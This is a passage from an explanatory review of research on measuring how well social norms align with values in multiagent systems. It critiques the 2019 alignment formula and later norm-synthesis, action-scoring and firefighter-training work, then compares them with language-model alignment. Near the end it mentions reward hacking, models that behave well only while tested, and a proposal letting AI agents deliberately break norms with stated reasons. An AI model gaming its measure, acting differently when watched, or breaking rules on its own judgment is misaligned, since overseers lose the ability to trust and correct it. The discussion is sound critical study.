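For personal gain, by contrast, the order of events matters. If α gains 3 and then 9, the steps score 1 and 0.75, but if it gains 9 and then 3, they score 1 and 0.25. Its final wealth is 12 in both cases.

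A more basic problem is that the formula measures how the world changes under a norm, not how much of that change the norm causes. Suppose the pay gap between men and women is narrowing for purely economic reasons, so that every yearly step scores 0.05 for equality. A rule about the colour of official envelopes would change none of these steps, yet it would also score 0.05. The formula can also fail to credit a norm that helps. In the game, players who start equal can only stay equal or become unequal, so no tax can get a positive score for strict equality. By the paper's convention, even the incremental tax is misaligned with equality, although it reduces inequality. *Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023), which restates the formula, gives the example of a rule to drive slowly that keeps a car safe the whole time but scores 0 for safety.

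Relative alignment largely fixes this if a norm is compared with having no norm. The envelope rule then scores 0 and the incremental tax 0.003. I think most readers would agree that the definition itself would have been better with this comparison built in.

The formulas for two of the four preferences do not match their descriptions. When α defects against a cooperator and the players move from (10, 10) to (19, 10), inequality rises from 0 to 0.47. An agent that wants personal gain only if equality is not lower should not welcome this, but the formula for that preference gives the move +0.24 because it actually rewards growing faster than the other player. The formula for equality provided that α's own gain is not lower gives the same move +0.25, since it measures only how equal the new state is, not whether equality has fallen. Because gains never fall in this game, this second formula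 is never negative and so cannot show any tax to be misaligned.

The paper does not give the players' starting state. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) uses the same payoffs and starts both players at zero. This is the natural choice, although the inequality formula then begins with 0/0, which has to be counted as 0. But a start at zero cannot produce the reported ranking n0 > n2 > n1 for an α that always cooperates and cares only about personal gain. For this α, n2 cuts each gain by a third and n1 cuts each by half. The preference divides every gain by the total so far, so these factors cancel and the three norms tie exactly.

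If α starts with a wealth of 10 instead, and β cooperates in five of the ten rounds, the scores are 0.119 for n0, 0.098 for n2 and 0.083 for n1, which matches the order the paper reports. But a positive starting wealth should also give the norms different scores when β always cooperates, and the paper reports a tie in that case. No single starting wealth for α fits both results, so either it varied between runs or at least one entry is wrong.

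The tie when both players choose at random is doubtful too. Sierra and colleagues attribute it to random play leading to an egalitarian society, which none of the norms makes less equal. The players do earn the same on average, but in any particular game one of them usually earns more by chance, and the formula scores particular games. Starting from zero, strict equality gives an expected final inequality of about 0.28 under n0 and 0.23 under n1, or alignments of −0.028 and −0.023. This 0.005 gap is larger than the 0.003 gap between the same two norms in the earlier example, where the paper does report a difference.

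None of this undermines the general idea, and the main result for strict equality still holds when one player's move is fixed. But the example is too fragile to be evidence that the definition matches what people mean by equality.

### Limits and open questions

Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that they assume every transition is equally likely. They point out that norms can make some states more likely than others and that agents do not usually choose at random. They suggest giving less weight to improbable paths when the probabilities are known, and perhaps more weight to important states or to the distant future.

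The assumption that players choose at random matters more than this suggests, because such players do not respond to a tax, and this conflicts with the idea that norms work through incentives. Players who cared only about their own gains would defect under all three norms, since defecting always earns more, whatever the other player does. They would then stay equal, and all three norms would score 0 for strict equality. The incremental tax also removes the reward for cooperation, as mutual cooperation and mutual defection both leave each player with 3. A tax that looks good when behaviour is held fixed may look bad once people adjust to it, and the example cannot show whether this would happen.

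The paper ends with three questions that can be stated precisely using the model. One is which subset of a given set of norms is best aligned with a group's values. This is a real design problem, and it is hard to solve by brute force because 20 candidate norms have more than a million subsets. Another is which subset of agents is best aligned with a given set of norms. If the group's score is an average, the answer is the one agent with the highest score, so the question is interesting only with a minimum group size or a different way of combining preferences.

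The last question is which method of combining individual preferences into a social one gives the highest alignment. If any method is allowed, the answer can be a bad one, because a method that adopts the preference of whichever member is most satisfied will score at least as high as any average, however dissatisfied the other members are.

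## Later uses of the definition and comparison with mainstream alignment research

The taxed prisoner's dilemma left out how the players would respond to each other. Montes and Sierra studied these responses in their 2020 paper. They removed the taxes and looked for pairs of strategies in which neither player could raise their own alignment score by switching alone. They call such a pair an alignment equilibrium, after the Nash equilibrium of game theory, which uses payoffs instead of alignment scores.

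They also changed the measure of equality. It now scores how equal the players are after each round on a scale from −1 to 1, and ignores how equal they were before. Players who start equal and stay equal therefore score 1 instead of 0, which fixes one oddity of the original formula. But two players who always defect also score 1, although they earn 3 a round and could each earn 6. Suppose one player cares about personal gain and the other about equality, and each picks a fixed probability of cooperating. The only equilibrium is for both to defect every time, the first because defecting earns more and the second to keep their earnings equal.

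### Searching for the best norms

*Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2022) extends a shorter 2021 paper that began the search for norms. Montes and Sierra describe each set of norms by adjustable numbers, such as tax rates, and use a program to search for the numbers that give the highest alignment. They define alignment as the expected score of the final state only, so hardship before that state still does not count.

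Their test case is a society of 200 agents with random starting wealth between 0 and 100, ranked into five equal groups. At each of ten steps, the agents pay tax at their group's rate into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is returned to the groups in set proportions. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The authorities catch each of them with a set probability, at most one half, and then collect the tax plus a fine. These rules make up four norms with twelve parameters in total. A genetic algorithm starts with 100 random versions of the norms, scores each on 500 simulated runs, and breeds new versions from the better ones.

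The score for equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness means evaders should end up in the poorest fifth, so its score is 1 if all of them do and −1 if none do.

| What the search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 0.34 | −0.59 |
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Product of the two | 0.71 | 0.88 |
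| The lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Under the norms that are best for fairness, about 96% of the evaders end up in the poorest fifth, compared with only about 36% under the norms that are best for equality. The fairness norms take 1% from the poorest group and return 2% of the fund to it, so its members have little chance of leaving. That group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 honest agents are stuck there too. Montes and Sierra acknowledge that these norms impoverish many law-abiding agents. The search selected them despite this harm because the fairness score doesn't measure how honest agents fare.

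The paper also corrects a weakness of the 2019 formula, which credits a norm with changes it did not cause. Montes and Sierra divide the credit among the norms using Shapley values from game theory, which average what each member adds to every possible coalition. The tax rates account for 0.50 of the 0.61 gain in equality over the starting state, and the fine accounts for 0.01. A norm that changes nothing gets 0. The agents' behaviour still does not respond to the norms. Evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, even when the tax rate is 72% of their wealth at every step. Montes and Sierra expect that the best norms would change if the agents could decide for themselves.

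### Judging actions instead of outcomes

Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, single out the 2019 definition as an exception in a field that seldom defines how norms promote values. They do not object to it directly, but they propose an alternative based on actions. Drawing on the ethics literature, they hold that a norm promotes a value because of how the action it regulates is judged under that value. Montes and Sierra had openly criticised Serramia's earlier work for taking as input a number for how far each norm supports each value, without justifying that number.

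The 2023 paper derives that number. Each value gives an action two scores from −1 to 1, a⁺ for doing it and a⁻ for not doing it. An obligation promotes the value by (a⁺ − a⁻) / 2, and a prohibition by the negative of that. The designer chooses what fraction of the obligation's score a permission gets. The method multiplies each score by the importance of the value and adds the results.

In one example, agents find rubbish in their way. Cleaning it up scores 0.8 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness, while leaving it scores 0 for civility and 0.5 for timeliness. An obligation to clean it up therefore gets 0.4 for civility and −0.5 for timeliness. If civility counts double, the total is 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3. The total is 0 for an obligation to clean up all rubbish in sight and −1 for permission to kick it aside, so the method selects the first rule.

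Scoring norms separately takes much less computation than simulating a society. Because the scores are simply added together, standard optimisation software can choose among many candidate norms while excluding incompatible ones, which makes the 2019 paper's question about the best subset much easier to answer. But the method requires each norm to work independently of the others. In the tax society, a fine achieves nothing unless somebody catches the evaders, and a sum of separate scores cannot express that dependence.

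Serramia and colleagues illustrate their method with data from the 2017 European Values Study, using it to recommend laws on divorce and on adoption by same-sex couples in Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic. They consider two values, religion and permissiveness. Religion is weighted by the share of respondents who find religion important, and permissiveness by the share who do not. Each value's score for adoption is the average answer, within the matching group, to the question whether same-sex couples are as good parents as other couples. For Sweden this gives 0.31 × 0.44 + 0.69 × 0.61 = 0.56, so the method recommends permitting adoption. It also recommends permitting divorce in Sweden, permitting both practices in the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

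But adding up two groups' averages, weighted by group size, gives the average of all respondents. The values therefore don't affect the result, which is simply that of an opinion poll. Serramia and colleagues offer the case only as a proof of concept, and with different weights the values would affect the result. Still, the calculation leads to a recommendation to ban adoption without considering what happens to any couple or child. A definition that compares states of the world would at least require someone to describe those consequences.

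Neither approach gives much detail on where the scores for a value come from. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) address this by representing a value as a branching diagram, with an abstract idea such as fairness at the top, more specific ideas below it, and, at the lowest level, properties that a program can check. Each item has an importance that may vary with the context. Properties can describe actions as well as outcomes, so the framework can represent both sides of the previous dispute.

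Their example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. For a group of single mothers, fairness meant not asking for more help than one offers. That meaning made no sense in a group where volunteers support older people, because the older people mostly ask for help. Fairness there meant dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The framework records both meanings and lets each community give the other's meaning zero importance.

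The formula for the mothers' version is the wrong way round. It counts the property as satisfied when requests divided by offers is greater than 1, and the score rises with that ratio. If the highest possible ratio is 10, a member who asks ten times and offers twice scores 0.44, while one who asks twice and offers ten times scores −0.8. The mistake got into the published paper, but anyone who compares the formula with its description can find it, which is an advantage of writing values down.

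### Scoring firefighters' decisions

*Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) keeps the 2019 definition's world of states and transitions and its scale from −1 to 1, but scores actions in their context rather than by their outcomes. It also keeps the values separate. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error with one reward for each value, to find Pareto-optimal plans, meaning those that cannot be improved on one value without doing worse on another.

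The scenario is a fire in a block of flats. Members of the Catalan Fire Brigade helped choose its two values, professionalism and proximity. Professionalism means following procedure and limiting risk to the firefighter, and proximity means responding quickly to the needs of the community. There are 400 possible states, each a combination of the fire's intensity, the number of people inside, and the firefighter's equipment, knowledge and health. At the start, the fire is moderate, four people are inside, the equipment is not ready, and the firefighter has poor knowledge and is unhurt.

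Preparing the equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism and −0.1 for proximity. Updating one's knowledge scores 1 for professionalism and −0.5 for proximity. Containing the fire reduces its severity by one level and scores 0.8 and 0.2, while aggressive suppression reduces it by two levels and scores 0.6 and 0.5. Evacuating one person always scores 1 for proximity, and also scores 1 for professionalism if the fire is out and knowledge is good. Going in unprepared lowers the firefighter's health by one level, and a moderate or worse fire lowers it by another. Losing a third level incapacitates the firefighter and ends the exercise.

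Osman and colleagues give no totals for whole plans, but the rules are simple enough that a reader can work out the totals by hand, ignoring chance events and any discount for later actions.

| Plan | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare, update, contain twice, evacuate four | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| Prepare, update, contain, suppress, evacuate four | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Evacuate at once, then again | below 2 | 2 |

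The first two plans are Pareto-optimal. The third, which incapacitates the firefighter with two people still inside, comes last because the framework adds up the scores. If it averaged the scores over the steps, as the 2019 formula does, rushing in would get a perfect 1 for proximity and the careful plans would get about 0.5.

In both of the best plans, the firefighter waits until the fire is out before rescuing the residents. Proximity is supposed to stand for rapid response, but a rescue earns the same proximity score whenever it happens. Waiting also never harms the residents in the model, because the state records the firefighter's health but not theirs. An experienced firefighter would probably spot this problem quickly. Discounting later actions would help, and so would adding a variable for the residents' condition.

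Osman and colleagues have implemented the system and simulated firefighters' actions. They hope to try it with the Catalan Fire Brigade, but no trainee has used it yet, and there is no evidence that the feedback changes how anyone behaves at a fire.

### Rules for a society and behaviour of a model

Outside this field, "alignment" usually refers to the AI system itself. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of alignment as the challenge of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Today the term is mostly applied to large language models.

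Both lines of work draw on the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who called for "provably beneficial" AI. Sierra and colleagues cite him, and Osman and d'Inverno take up his goal of intelligence "provably aligned with human values". In 2016 Russell and his colleagues formalised the idea as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer the reward from the person's behaviour, so it has a reason to watch and to accept correction. The 2019 definition instead starts with values that somebody has already written down, and is used to calculate whether a rule serves them.

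Working on the rules makes sense when nobody controls all the agents. Montes and Sierra point out that the host of an online platform usually did not build the programs that use it and cannot look inside them. By contrast, a company that trains a language model can change the model but has little control over the many settings in which people will use it.

The Catalan work and mainstream alignment both use written values, though mainstream methods also learn values from people, for instance by training a model on human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. In the Catalan work, designers or experts write the values as formulas. AI companies write theirs in ordinary language, which covers far more situations than a formula can but leaves much more to interpretation. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI a Model Spec. The public can read and dispute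 both, but readers cannot tell from them what a model has actually learned.

The gap between the 2019 paper and mainstream alignment research is widest on compliance. The paper assumes a system in which forbidden actions are impossible. Some rules for AI agents do work this way, as when a company withholds the password to a database, but for most rules, developers have to train a model to follow them and then check whether it does.

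Badly specified values are a problem for both lines of research. The honest agents trapped in poverty and the residents left waiting are small examples of what AI researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A trained model may also pursue goals that nobody specified, or behave well only while someone is testing it. The alignment formula does not account for either problem, because it takes the agents' behaviour as given. Sabater-Mir's older work on reputation comes closer to these problems, since it dealt with sellers who build a good name in order to exploit it.

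The argument for explicit norms is that people can inspect, debate and correct them before anyone gets hurt. Critics can reply that this works only in worlds small enough to describe in full. The firefighting model has 400 states with one firefighter, and would have about 27 trillion with ten if each had their own equipment, knowledge and health. Barez and Torr, who applied the definition to AI systems, illustrate it with a car that has three possible states, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested their version empirically. With sampling, the designer doesn't have to list every path, but somebody still has to describe the states, and nobody has a usable list of states for an open-ended conversation.

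The objection rules out using the formula to align a language model as a whole. It is weaker where software already keeps an explicit record, as in a market, a payment system or a queue for hospital beds, because the designer then needs to describe only the transactions, whatever kind of agent carries them out.

### Where the two lines meet

Some researchers already draw on both literatures. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) cites the Catalan group's papers alongside work on AI safety. De Vos also co-wrote *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda presented at the AAMAS conference. It concerns systems in which each actor is a person or organisation together with an AI agent that acts for them. Such a system is in equilibrium when its norms and its members'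 values agree, so that an actor can follow both.

The 2019 definition assumes compliance, but under the agenda actors may break a norm if they can justify it, and a pattern of violations counts as evidence that the norm needs revising. When most passengers ignore a strict rule on masks, for example, either the rule or the passengers' values may have to change. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures of whether people obey because they agree or because they fear punishment, and of how far a norm promotes a value. The degree of alignment was an early attempt to measure how far a norm promotes a value, though they do not cite it. They report no experiments, and the measures they describe do not exist yet.

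Many AI safety researchers would worry about their proposal that actors could deliberately test the limits of a norm through low-risk violations that serve a value, and give their reasons, so that the organisation learns where its rules are wrong. This is a familiar way for people to reform a bad rule, but letting an AI agent do it requires confidence that the agent's stated reason is its real one. The agenda makes the person or organisation behind each agent accountable for what it does, with greater accountability for more autonomous agents, but they may be no better able to check the reason than anyone else.
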